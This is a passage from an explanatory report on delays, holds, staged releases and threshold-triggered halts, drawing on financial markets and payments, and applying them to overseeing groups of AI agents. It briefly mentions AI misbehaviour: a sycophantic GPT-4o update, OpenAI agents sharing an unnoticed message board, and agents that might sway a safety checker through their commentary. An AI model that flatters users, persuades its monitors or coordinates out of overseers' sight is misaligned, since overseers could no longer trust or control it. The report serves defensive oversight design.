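Cutting the forwarding limit from 20 to 5 adds only about two rounds, because the message still multiplies at every step. Even with a limit of one, it keeps spreading unless fewer than one person in 255 forwards it. Limits are also looser in practice, since someone in only three groups never reaches a limit of five, and WhatsApp's rule covers a single act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the message again.

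Since April 2020, WhatsApp has let users forward a message to only one chat at a time once it has passed through a chain of five or more forwards. The company reported that the number of these much-forwarded messages then fell by 70 per cent. That figure is the company's own and doesn't distinguish rumours from harmless messages.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Interventions to Reduce the Spread of Viral Misinformation*, studied Twitter instead. They fitted a model of viral spread to 10.5 million posts about false or misleading claims in the 2020 US election, and used it to estimate the effects of measures such as removing posts, suspending accounts, limiting how far fast-spreading posts could travel, and prompting users to think before sharing. Each measure was unlikely to do much alone unless the platform applied it severely, but modest versions of several together reduced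 the spread substantially. Models can't show how users would adapt, but both models suggest that a rate limit works best alongside another measure that uses the extra time.

WhatsApp has trouble using that extra time. De Freitas Melo and colleagues describe a window in their simulation, about 50 rounds in, when many people have seen a message but have not yet forwarded it. Blocking the message then would prevent most of the spread. But WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its own staff can't read them. Reviewers can use the time only for messages that users report or that fact-checkers see by joining public groups, as the researchers did.

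### Holds on payments

A hold takes effect before the harm occurs and can last long enough for a person to investigate. Both matter for bank transfers, because scammers usually move the money elsewhere as soon as it arrives.

Most online transfers between British banks take seconds, and the law used to require banks to complete them by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to hold a payment for up to four business days after the customer orders it. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer, and must need more time to contact the customer or somebody else, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or late fees. Suspicion triggers this hold, so it isn't strictly a standing delay, and most customers never notice it.

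In Singapore, when a customer sets up a new digital security token (the phone software that approves transactions), banks impose a 12-hour wait before anyone can use it for high-risk activities such as adding a new payee or raising a transfer limit. Every customer waits, including those who have just bought a new phone. A thief who has taken over an account has to wait too, which gives the owner half a day to notice the bank's alert and freeze the account. Since October 2025, the main retail banks have also held for 24 hours, or refused, online transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within a day, if the account holds at least S$50,000.

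A hold can give a bank time to see a pattern that no single payment shows. A £4,000 transfer to a builder looks ordinary on Monday but suspicious by Thursday if nine customers of other banks have reported the same builder. The bank has to receive those reports, so a hold is more useful where banks share information quickly.

The money these holds have saved is hard to measure. In Britain, a rule that makes banks refund most victims took effect only about three weeks before the new power to hold payments, so comparing losses before and after can't separate the effects of the two. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that losses from scams in which victims make the payment themselves were about 12 per cent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although there were fewer cases. These figures don't support a claim that holds have solved the problem, but they don't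 show that holds fail either.

Holds work poorly when the victim believes the scammer. Scammers often coach victims to tell the bank that they know the recipient, and can stay in touch with them until the hold ends. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account, initially for 30 days, if the person refuses to believe they are being scammed. This addresses the coaching problem, but it overrides people's decisions about their own money.

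### Timelocks

A timelock is a hold written into software. On some blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls, the owners of a service's tokens vote on changes to its code. After a vote, the timelock delays the approved change. During the delay, anyone can inspect the new code, and users who dislike the change can withdraw their money.

The lending service Compound and the exchange Uniswap both have two-day timelocks. In July 2024, a group of large token holders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a fund the group ran. Other users protested, the two sides compromised, and the proposer cancelled the transfer before it took effect.

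The same timelock had done harm three years earlier. In September 2021, Compound's voters approved an update with a mistake that nobody caught during the vote or the wait. Once in force, the update let some users claim tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens that the service didn't owe them. People noticed quickly, but the correction took about a week because every change, whether a repair or an attack, had to go through the same review, vote and wait.

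An emergency bypass would solve that problem, but an attacker may be able to use it too. Beanstalk, a service that issued its own digital currency, allowed a two-thirds vote to put a proposal into force after one day. In April 2022, an attacker published a harmful proposal, waited a day, and then borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction. The attacker used the loan to get enough votes to pass the proposal, which emptied the service's reserves. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. Its users could have read the proposal during that day, but nobody stopped it.

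An emergency group is therefore safer if it can only pause the system or cancel a pending change, but then nobody can repair the code quickly. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, accepts the risk of letting such a group make changes. Major changes there normally wait at least about two weeks after a vote, but any nine of the twelve members of an elected security council, acting together, can make an emergency change immediately.

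Reviewers also need to know that what they inspect is what will take effect. In May 2023, an attacker persuaded voters at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, to approve a proposal and then replaced its code. A longer wait would have helped only if somebody had checked the code again at the end.

### Staged release

Staged release gives a change to a small share of users first and delays it for the rest. Apple, for example, lets developers deliver an app update automatically to 1 per cent of users on the first day, 2 per cent on the second and everyone on the seventh. The developer can stop the release at any point if crash reports come in.

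When an update goes to every computer at once, even a quick response can be too late. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' Windows computers that were online. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. CrowdStrike has since started releasing updates of this kind in stages.

A small first stage is good at revealing faults that affect users one by one. If a fault strikes each user with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once among n users is

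1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a system with a million users, a release stage that covers 1 per cent of them reaches 10,000 people. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 will almost certainly appear at that stage, but one that affects one in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing, though it would affect about ten people at full release.

Patterns that come from interactions are much harder to catch. If a problem arises only when two users of the new version meet, a stage that reaches 1 per cent of users contains only one in 10,000 of the pairs that a full release would. Other patterns appear only above a minimum number of users. A navigation app can send 1 per cent of drivers down a side street without trouble but cause a jam when it sends everyone. A trial with a dozen agents might never have produced the message board that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents came to share.

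A developer can reduce this blind spot by releasing first to a group of users who interact with each other. Releasing the navigation update to every driver in one small town would show the jam, because the drivers there would interact as they would after a full release. For the same reason, a developer could release an AI agent to every department of one company before offering it to a few people in each of a hundred companies. The results may not carry over to a bigger town or a different company, but they are better evidence about interactions than results from a random 1 per cent of users.

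The developer also has to measure the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days after the release was complete. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the small group of users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive figures. More time at that stage would probably have produced more of the same figures. (Waiting periods between one AI model and the next raise different questions, because the users may be other AI systems.)

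### Delays for AI agents from several organisations

If agents from many companies trade with each other, no company can see the whole pattern or stop it alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, considers a case where many people let an agent choose their insurer or energy supplier. A small price cut could prompt a large share of these agents to switch at once. The supplier might respond to the surge by raising its price, which would send the agents to the next supplier, and so on.

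The report suggests several controls, including a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. This would give suppliers, regulators and other agents longer to respond, which the report expects to slow and dampen the feedback. The operator of the shared marketplace would also monitor how closely the agents' actions matched. Unlike the delay, which always applies, tiered circuit breakers would act only if the actions matched too closely, first slowing the agents down and then, if necessary, pausing the whole system.

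Another suggestion is closer to an ordinary hold. Before a deal, both agents would record its terms in a standard form, and the people they act for would have a clearance period to cancel. In one example from the report, an agent has permission to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating, but the agent checked its permission only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would let the owner catch the mistake, provided the seller hasn't already shipped the goods.

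Nobody appears to have tested a mandatory transaction delay for AI agents. Reid and colleagues report no test of their own, and cite Hadfield and Koh's chapter *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) in support of the idea. Hadfield and Koh warn that many copies of the same agent could make the same mistake together, and ask how best to guard against the resulting fragility, but they neither propose nor test such a delay.

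The closest experiment is probably in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which recorded how three AI models responded to news and price changes, then simulated a market for one share in which hundreds of agents behaved the same way. An automatic freeze on orders, combined with firm limits on losses, stopped the agents from causing or worsening crashes. That is evidence for triggered halts, but Wang and Saxena also varied how often the agents made decisions. In a crash that the agents did not start, the price fell 9.2 per cent with no agents in the market. With 400 agents, it fell 35.9 per cent when they decided every minute, 24.6 per cent when they decided every two minutes, and 17.3 per cent every four. Slower decisions gave other traders more time to absorb the agents' sales.

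This makes it plausible that slowing agents down would help, but a transaction delay works differently. Wang and Saxena's slower agents still based their decisions on recent prices. Under a mandatory delay, an agent's decision takes effect later, when the price it responded to may be out of date. That can make a feedback loop less stable.

Suppose one energy supplier charges £10 more than another. In each round, customers switch and the suppliers adjust, which removes 80 per cent of the gap that the customers responded to. Without a delay, the gap falls from £10 to £2 and then to 40p. If decisions take effect two rounds late, the gap g follows

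g(t+1) = g(t) − 0.8 × g(t−2).

The gap now stays at £10 for two rounds while the first decisions wait, and then falls to £2. But more decisions based on the £10 gap are still waiting, and they push the prices too far. The other supplier becomes £15.60 dearer, then the first becomes more than £21 dearer, and the swings keep growing. Without the delay, the market would have settled in a few rounds.

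This is a toy example, and a delay could still slow a sell-off in which every sale prompts more sales. Letting agents check the current price and cancel before a transaction takes effect would remove some of the overshoot, although they might then all cancel together. A fixed delay also doesn't spread orders out. If 400 orders arrive within four minutes and each waits ten minutes, they still take effect within four minutes of each other. Random waits would spread them out, but some customers would get worse prices by chance.

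Reid and colleagues recommend caps on how many actions each agent can take and how much it can spend, but an owner can get around these caps by running many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. If each agent could take ten actions a minute, the average owner could take about 880. A cap on each owner would close this loophole, but only if the marketplace can reliably identify each agent's owner.

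All these measures also need a marketplace that every transaction passes through. On the open internet, agents can deal with each other directly, and Reid and colleagues note that no single operator there could halt a spreading failure. Agents in a hurry could also avoid a standing delay by using a service without one.

### Matching the delay to the pattern

A designer can narrow the choice by asking what kind of pattern she expects and whether anyone can reverse the action afterwards.

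| Kind of delay | Pattern it suits | Can the action be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump (under a millisecond) | One machine exploiting another's out-of-date price | Usually not, so the exchange has to update its prices during the delay |
| Batch auction (a tenth of a second to minutes) | Races to be first; far more sellers than buyers | Usually not, but software can examine the whole batch before it trades |
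| Rate limit | Fast spread through many small actions | Best if it can, because some actions always get through |
| Hold (hours to days) | Fraud or error in one large action; several pending actions with the same recipient | Not afterwards, so reviewers need the power to cancel during the hold |
| Staged release to random users (days to weeks) | Faults that affect users one by one | It has to be, or the first users bear permanent harm |
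| Staged release to a whole group | Problems that come from users interacting | It has to be, at least within that group |
| Transaction delay for AI agents (untested) | Many agents making the same move at once | Often not, so agents and their owners need to be able to cancel before it takes effect |

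## Halts that a threshold sets off

A triggered halt, unlike a standing delay, requires the designer to decide in advance what trouble will look like. She has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, how much of the system to stop and for how long. US stock exchanges have been revising these choices since 1988, usually after something went wrong.

### Choosing what to measure

The quantity being measured has to change when the pattern appears, and it is easy to pick one that doesn't. Suppose 100 shopping agents each buy something about once an hour, at random times, and then all start buying in the same minute. Each agent still makes about one purchase an hour, so no threshold on hourly purchases per agent would detect the change, but purchases per minute across the group jump from about two to 100.

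Useful measures of emergent patterns therefore usually combine or compare many actions. In OpenAI's incident of July 2026, overseers would probably have learned more from the number of agents writing to the same software store than from any measure of a single agent's work. Statisticians have also developed alarms for changes in how closely many data series move together, the subject of *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024).

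### False alarms against delay

Even a well-chosen measure fluctuates when nothing is wrong, so a low threshold causes false alarms and a high one makes detection slow. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out the usual goal, which is to minimize the detection delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen level.

The standard method is the CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum". It works like this:

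1. Take the new observation and work out how likely it would be if the change had happened, and how likely if it had not.
2. Divide the first figure by the second and take the natural logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the observation fits the change better.
3. Add it to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

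In symbols, if p₀ is the normal distribution of the data and p₁ the distribution after the change, the total after observation xₙ is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log[p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ)]).

Suppose the observations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and trouble raises the average to 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then the observation minus 0.5. In this example, trouble starts at the fourth observation.

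| Observation | Amount to add | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 (reset) |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 (reset) |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Without the reset, a quiet month would push the total far below zero, and new evidence of trouble would first have to bring it back up to zero.

A total of h means that the observations since the last reset are e^h times as likely under "trouble" as under "no trouble". When nothing is wrong, a run starting at any given observation gets that far with a probability of at most e^−h. The average time between false alarms is therefore at least about

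e^h observations.

After a real change, the total climbs by an average amount I per observation, so the detection delay is about

h / I observations.

I is the information gained per observation (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the change). If the two are the same, as with the shopping agents' hourly counts, I is zero and the alarm is useless. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal for a standard worst-case measure of delay.

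For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5.

| Observations per false alarm (at least) | Threshold h | Delay in observations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | about 9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | about 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | about 28 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about nine observations to the delay. Suppose a team takes one reading a minute and has a real problem about once a year. With h at 9.2, it could get a false alarm every week, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. With h at 13.8, false alarms come nearly two years apart on average, and the alarm for a real problem comes about nine minutes later than it would at 9.2. The extra delay is usually worth accepting, though less so if the harm doubles every ten minutes.

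The e^h figure is a minimum for the average gap between false alarms. With this bell curve, a standard approximation puts the average gap at h = 9.2 at about 64,000 observations rather than 10,000, so a team that simulates its own system can often use a lower threshold. Individual gaps can be much shorter than the average because false alarms arrive more or less at random. A rule that averages one per 10,000 observations still has about a 10 per cent chance of giving one in the first 1,000.

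Small changes take much longer to detect (*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, 2015). For normally distributed data, I, the information per observation, is half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. Reducing the shift from one standard deviation to a quarter of one therefore divides I by 16, which raises the delay at h = 9.2 from about 18 observations to nearly 300.

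### When the pattern is new

These formulas assume that the designer knows what both normal behaviour and trouble look like. With a new pattern, she may know neither.

If she expects a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is a quarter of that, the observations still fit normal operation better than the shift she expected. The total tends to fall instead of rise, so the alarm goes off only after a chance run of observations that resemble the larger shift. At h = 9.2 this takes about 1,400 observations on average, compared with nearly 300 for a rule designed for the smaller shift. *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) derives how the delay grows with the threshold for a variant of the rule. The growth is linear when the real change is closer to the expected one than to normal, quadratic when it is halfway between them, and exponential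 when it is closer to normal.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. A rule designed for the quarter-sized shift detects the full-sized one after about 42 observations instead of 18. When in doubt, it is therefore better to design for a smaller change than expected.

A designer can also run several rules at once and stop when any of them raises an alarm. Ten rules give up to ten times as many false alarms, but raising each threshold by 2.3 cancels the increase and adds fewer than five observations to the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift. A designer can therefore watch for many kinds of trouble with little added delay, as long as someone has identified a quantity that each kind would change.

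Mistakes about normal behaviour do more to worsen the false-alarm rate. If ordinary growth in use raises the normal average by half a standard deviation, a false alarm occurs about every 110 observations instead of every 10,000 or more. Busy periods also tend to cluster, so the readings aren't independent, and the guarantee on false alarms may fail even if the average is right.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo's *E-detectors* (2022) offers a method that needs less knowledge. It requires only a claim about normal behaviour, such as that no more than 2 per cent of actions fail on average. The method works like a gambler who puts up a new pound every minute and bets against this claim, at odds that can't make her money on average while the claim is true. After n minutes of normal behaviour, she has no more than £n on average. If the alarm sounds when she has £10,000, false alarms come at least 10,000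 minutes apart on average, whatever the exact distribution. The method can be slower than a rule built for a known change, and someone still has to decide what to bet on.

### The US rules

US stock exchanges use simpler thresholds that traders can calculate themselves. The market-wide rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history of these rules. The exchanges and FINRA wrote it with advisers from six large trading and investment firms.

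| Fall since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. The fall since the previous close is the sum of the day's price changes, so the rule resembles a crude CUSUM that resets once a day. If the index rises 3 per cent in the morning, it has to fall almost 10 per cent from its peak to cause a halt. The index could fall 6 per cent every day for a week without causing one.

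The exchanges set the first thresholds in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12 and 19 per cent. Share prices rose so much that by October 1997 even a higher threshold of 350 points was only about 4.5 per cent. On 27 October the Dow fell that far, and the market stopped for 30 minutes. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the fall passed 550 points and the market closed for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low and that there had been little sign of the shortage of buyers that would justify a halt.

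Under the 1988 rules, the first halt lasted an hour. The exchanges cut it to 30 minutes in 1996 because computers could handle large backlogs of orders faster. In 1998 they switched the thresholds to percentages, starting at 10 per cent. After the 2010 flash crash, which didn't set off a halt, they lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent and shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes, about as long as trading firms had needed in 2010 to check that their systems were sound.

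Separate rules, called Limit Up-Limit Down, cover individual shares and funds. Throughout the day, the exchanges recalculate a price band around the average price of the last five minutes. For shares above $3, the band normally extends 5 per cent either side for larger companies and 10 per cent for smaller ones. Cheaper shares have wider bands. No trade can take place outside the band. If the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for at least five minutes, as *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) summarises. More than 90 per cent of these episodes end in under five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The 15-second wait therefore prevents many unnecessary halts, while the band protects traders from the worst prices in the meantime.

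In the same order, the SEC described the trade-off between missed alarms and false ones. Wide bands let people trade at prices far from a share's value, while narrow bands stop trading when the price is still adjusting. Until 2020 the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. The exchanges found that an unusual number of halts came at or just after 9:45, when the bands narrowed, and that some were unrelated to volatility. They proposed using the narrower bands from the start of the day. Past data suggested that this could quadruple halts and near-halts in shares at the opening, but the exchanges expected traders to adjust their quotes, and the SEC approved the change.

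SEC economists found that halts were far more common among shares of smaller companies, even though those shares have wider bands. A band of a given width evidently restricts some shares more than others. The exchanges' own *LULD 2025 Annual Report* concluded that the bands needed no further adjustment. The exchanges have also proposed price bands for overnight trading. According to the LULD Plan, these are expected to take effect on 6 December 2026.

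### 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, these two sets of rules failed in opposite ways. After foreign markets fell heavily, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2 per cent below its previous close, according to the SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). By 9:35 it was down 7.8 per cent.

The official index never fell by more than 5.2 per cent, so the market-wide halt didn't start. The index used prices only from the exchange where each share has its main listing, and the New York Stock Exchange was slow to open that day. By 9:35, trading had begun there in only 38 per cent of its companies in the index. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices, according to the summary of the study in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The shares held by the tracking fund had lost about 8 per cent at real-time prices, so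 an up-to-date index would probably have set off the halt.

It is hard to say whether a 15-minute halt would have been better. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, so the halt might have outlasted the problem, but it might also have spared many people from selling at very low prices.

The single-share rules set off well over a thousand halts. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) counted 505 after falling prices and 773 after rising ones. BlackRock sells many of the funds affected, so it had an interest in blaming the rules, but by its count most of the halts interrupted a recovery.

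Part of the reason was how trading restarted. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most of the funds, held an auction after each halt but didn't let the price move far from the last trade. For anything priced above $50, the limit was 1 per cent.

Suppose a fund is worth $100, but panic selling has pushed its price to $70 and caused a halt. It can reopen at $70.70 at most. Buyers quickly push the price to the top of a 5 per cent band, at about $74.24, where it gets stuck and trading stops for another five minutes. The fund goes through six halts, half an hour in all, before its price gets back to $99.58.

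NYSE Arca later said these limits had been too narrow and proposed 3 per cent for the most expensive group (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, Federal Register, 2015). In the example, that would have prevented only one halt. SEC staff also found that the limits had slowed the funds' recovery, according to FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The exchanges then agreed on a better fix, which took effect in November 2017. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within the limits, the auction continues a little longer with wider limits.

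The rules also treated one market-wide event as hundreds of separate ones. SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that funds which normally moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt. A fund could be halted while the shares it held were trading, or the other way round, which made it risky to buy the fund even at an obviously low price.

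### China's breakers and the magnet effect

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 per cent in the early afternoon. Its loss reached 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index crossed both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, reaching the second only a couple of minutes after trading restarted. The regulator suspended the rules that evening, after four days of trading.

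A seller who saw the index down 5 per cent knew that if it fell another two percentage points, she would be unable to sell until the next day. That gave her a reason to sell at once, even if she would otherwise have waited. When many traders reason this way, their selling speeds up the fall that triggers the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

The US rules of 1997 had a similar fault. The two thresholds were only 200 points apart, and after 3 p.m. the second one closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that these features may have added to the selling after the first halt.

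In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled the effect mathematically, which let them compare the same market with and without a breaker. Nobody can do this on a real trading day. As the price neared the threshold, volatility rose sharply, trading surged, and the chance of reaching the threshold went up. They report that market data support these predictions.

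Evidence from China supports this. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts did not steady the market and made prices take longer to settle. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that shares close to their daily price limits moved towards them faster when a market-wide halt was near. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong once the index came within 3 per cent of the threshold for a halt. This finding is based on a small group of shares that hit their upper limits during the collapse.

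Other studies find no magnet effect. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) examined mainland Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011 and found that their prices moved more slowly as they approached their daily limits. The difference may be that when a single share hits its limit, traders can still trade it at that price or sell something else, but they can do neither when the whole market closes.

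A market that has just fallen 5 per cent is quite likely to fall further whether or not a threshold is near, so real data can easily mislead researchers. To show a magnet effect, they need to find that prices fall faster near a threshold than in an equally severe fall with no threshold nearby.

One possible remedy for the magnet effect is to have volatility set off the halt instead of the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reports a weaker magnet effect with such a halt, but only in a theoretical model, and traders might learn to anticipate a volatility threshold too.

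### March 2020

The US market-wide halts had a much fuller test when COVID-19 spread. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, the index fell 7 per cent and trading stopped. The first three halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came one second after it.

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group found that quotes were less volatile after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, was also favourable.

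Both groups represent the exchanges that run the halts, and neither could observe what would have happened without them. A halt starts when the market is at its most extreme, so the market would often calm down afterwards even without one. The halts also didn't prevent further falls, as the index later dropped below its halt level on all four days and closed below it on three.

That is not necessarily a failure, since investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less. But this kind of trigger is limited, because a 7 per cent fall sets it off whether the cause is a pandemic or a faulty program. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the magnet-effect model, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether trading needed to pause so often during a major fundamental shock.

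The main evidence against a magnet effect in the United States also comes from March 2020. The index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching the 7 per cent threshold, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching the 13 per cent threshold. The Working Group took this as a sign that the thresholds were not pulling prices towards them. In 2016 a committee of SEC advisers had proposed raising the first threshold to 10 per cent because of what had happened in China. The one member who also sat on the Working Group dropped the idea after seeing the data.

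This shows that a US halt doesn't inevitably pull prices down to its threshold. It is weaker evidence about whether traders rush at all. There were only four halts, and three began so soon after the opening that traders hardly had time to rush. The first two US thresholds also pause trading for just 15 minutes. The threshold that closes the market for the day is at 20 per cent, and nobody has yet seen how traders behave near it. Both sides may therefore be right, with the magnet effect appearing mainly when a halt is close and would lock traders in for a long time.

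### Several thresholds and several venues

A designer can reduce the risk of a rush by using several thresholds with mild early responses. The single-share rules do this by first blocking extreme prices, then waiting 15 seconds, and then stopping trade. For a group of AI agents, the first threshold might halve their permitted rate of action, the second might hold only irreversible actions, and the third might stop the group.

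The gap between thresholds should also be wide enough for people to use the first halt before the system reaches the second threshold. Otherwise, the second adds little except a reason to hurry. China left two percentage points between its first and second thresholds, while the United States now leaves six. Thresholds should scale with the system, too. A limit of 1,000 actions an hour may be sensible for ten agents but will cause constant halts for a hundred, just as a fixed number of points did in 1997.

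Halts that stop only part of a connected system need coordination. In March 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the automatic halt signal that stock exchanges use. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute after prices crossed each threshold. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

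The thresholds did not match either. Futures on the index could fall by only 5 per cent overnight. On three of the four mornings they were stuck at that limit, so traders could not tell whether the share market was about to open 5 per cent down or 10. The exchange has since raised the overnight limit to 7 per cent. After a 15-minute halt, it also now reopens these futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders have some recent prices to go by. Coordinated halts therefore don't have to start and end together, but someone has to choose the order.

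Each of these failures leaves a different trace, which helps a team work out what to repair.

| Problem | What shows in the data | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Normal levels have grown past the threshold | Halts become more frequent and start at fairly ordinary values | United States, October 1997 |
| The measured quantity is out of date | No halt, although closely related measures have crossed the threshold | S&P 500 index, August 2015 |
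| The rule itself causes halts | Halts bunch at the moment when a setting changes | Price bands at 9:45 a.m., before 2020 |
| Restart limits are too tight | The same item halts again and again, often while recovering | Funds, August 2015 |
| Thresholds are too close together | Activity speeds up near a threshold, and a second halt soon follows the first | China, January 2016 |
| Venues are not coordinated | Activity continues in connected systems after the halt | Futures and options, March 2020 |

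A team can collect this kind of data without waiting for an accident. It can run other thresholds silently on the live system, record when each would have caused a halt, and check afterwards what was happening at the time. This reveals false alarms and missed problems with fairly little effort, but it cannot reveal a magnet effect, because nobody rushes to act before a halt they don't expect.

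## What reviewers do during a pause, and how it ends

Stopping a system gives people time, but they may not use it to understand anything. When OpenAI's cyber tests stopped in early July 2026, responders repaired a server but apparently didn't ask why the agents were writing to each other. People under pressure tend to fix whatever is visibly broken, so a designer has to decide in advance what else they will do during a pause.

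### A procedure for the review

A review during a pause can follow five steps:

1. Before the system ever runs, agree on the question that reviewers will have to answer.
2. When the pause begins, save a copy of the record before anyone repairs anything.
3. Look at all the actions together before reading any of them singly.
4. Leave the decision to one named person who has the authority to keep the system stopped.
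5. Write down the finding before the system restarts.

"Are any of these agents exchanging files?" is a better question than "Is anything wrong?" because the reviewer has to look something up to answer it. A tired reviewer can answer "no" to the second question after a glance. To find patterns that nobody has thought of, she could ask what many agents are doing today that hardly any did last week, and why. The team should also agree on what to do after each answer, including "we can't tell", before anyone is impatient for the system to restart.

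The saved record should include the logs, the agents' files and messages, their permissions, and any actions still waiting to take effect. Repairs can destroy this evidence. Rebuilding a server, for example, may wipe the files that show who was using it. If harm is still spreading, staff have to contain it before they save the record, but disconnecting a machine usually preserves more evidence than wiping it.

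Reviewers need to see all the agents' actions together because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose one agent copies a customer list to a shared folder, a second converts the list to another format, and a third emails the folder's contents to a supplier. Each agent may have permission for its own step, and only someone who sees all three steps can tell that customer data has left the company. A reviewer should therefore start with counts and connections, such as which kinds of action have become more common and which agents use the same files.

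The reviewer can then read some actions at random. If she reads 30, she has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing a problem that affects one action in ten, but only a 26 per cent chance if it affects one in a hundred. Finding no problems in the sample is therefore weak evidence that there are no rare ones.

It also makes sense for reviewers to look at what an agent did before reading its explanations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automated checker that approves or blocks its actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. When the checker could also read the commentary and the output of the agent's tools, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. An agent's explanations may sway human reviewers just as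 easily.

The person who decides how the pause ends should not have a launch date that depends on the decision. That person needs access to the evidence and a deputy for nights and holidays. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

The written finding can be half a page long. It should give the answer, the evidence for it, whatever the reviewers could not explain, and the decision. A note like this might have alerted senior staff at OpenAI to the message board that responders had found in June.

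### Whether friction makes people think

All this assumes that people use a pause to think. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a technique meant to make people think. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

The best-known trial with AI advice is reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In it, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI advised them and was right about the ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs that made them click to see the advice, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen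 showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

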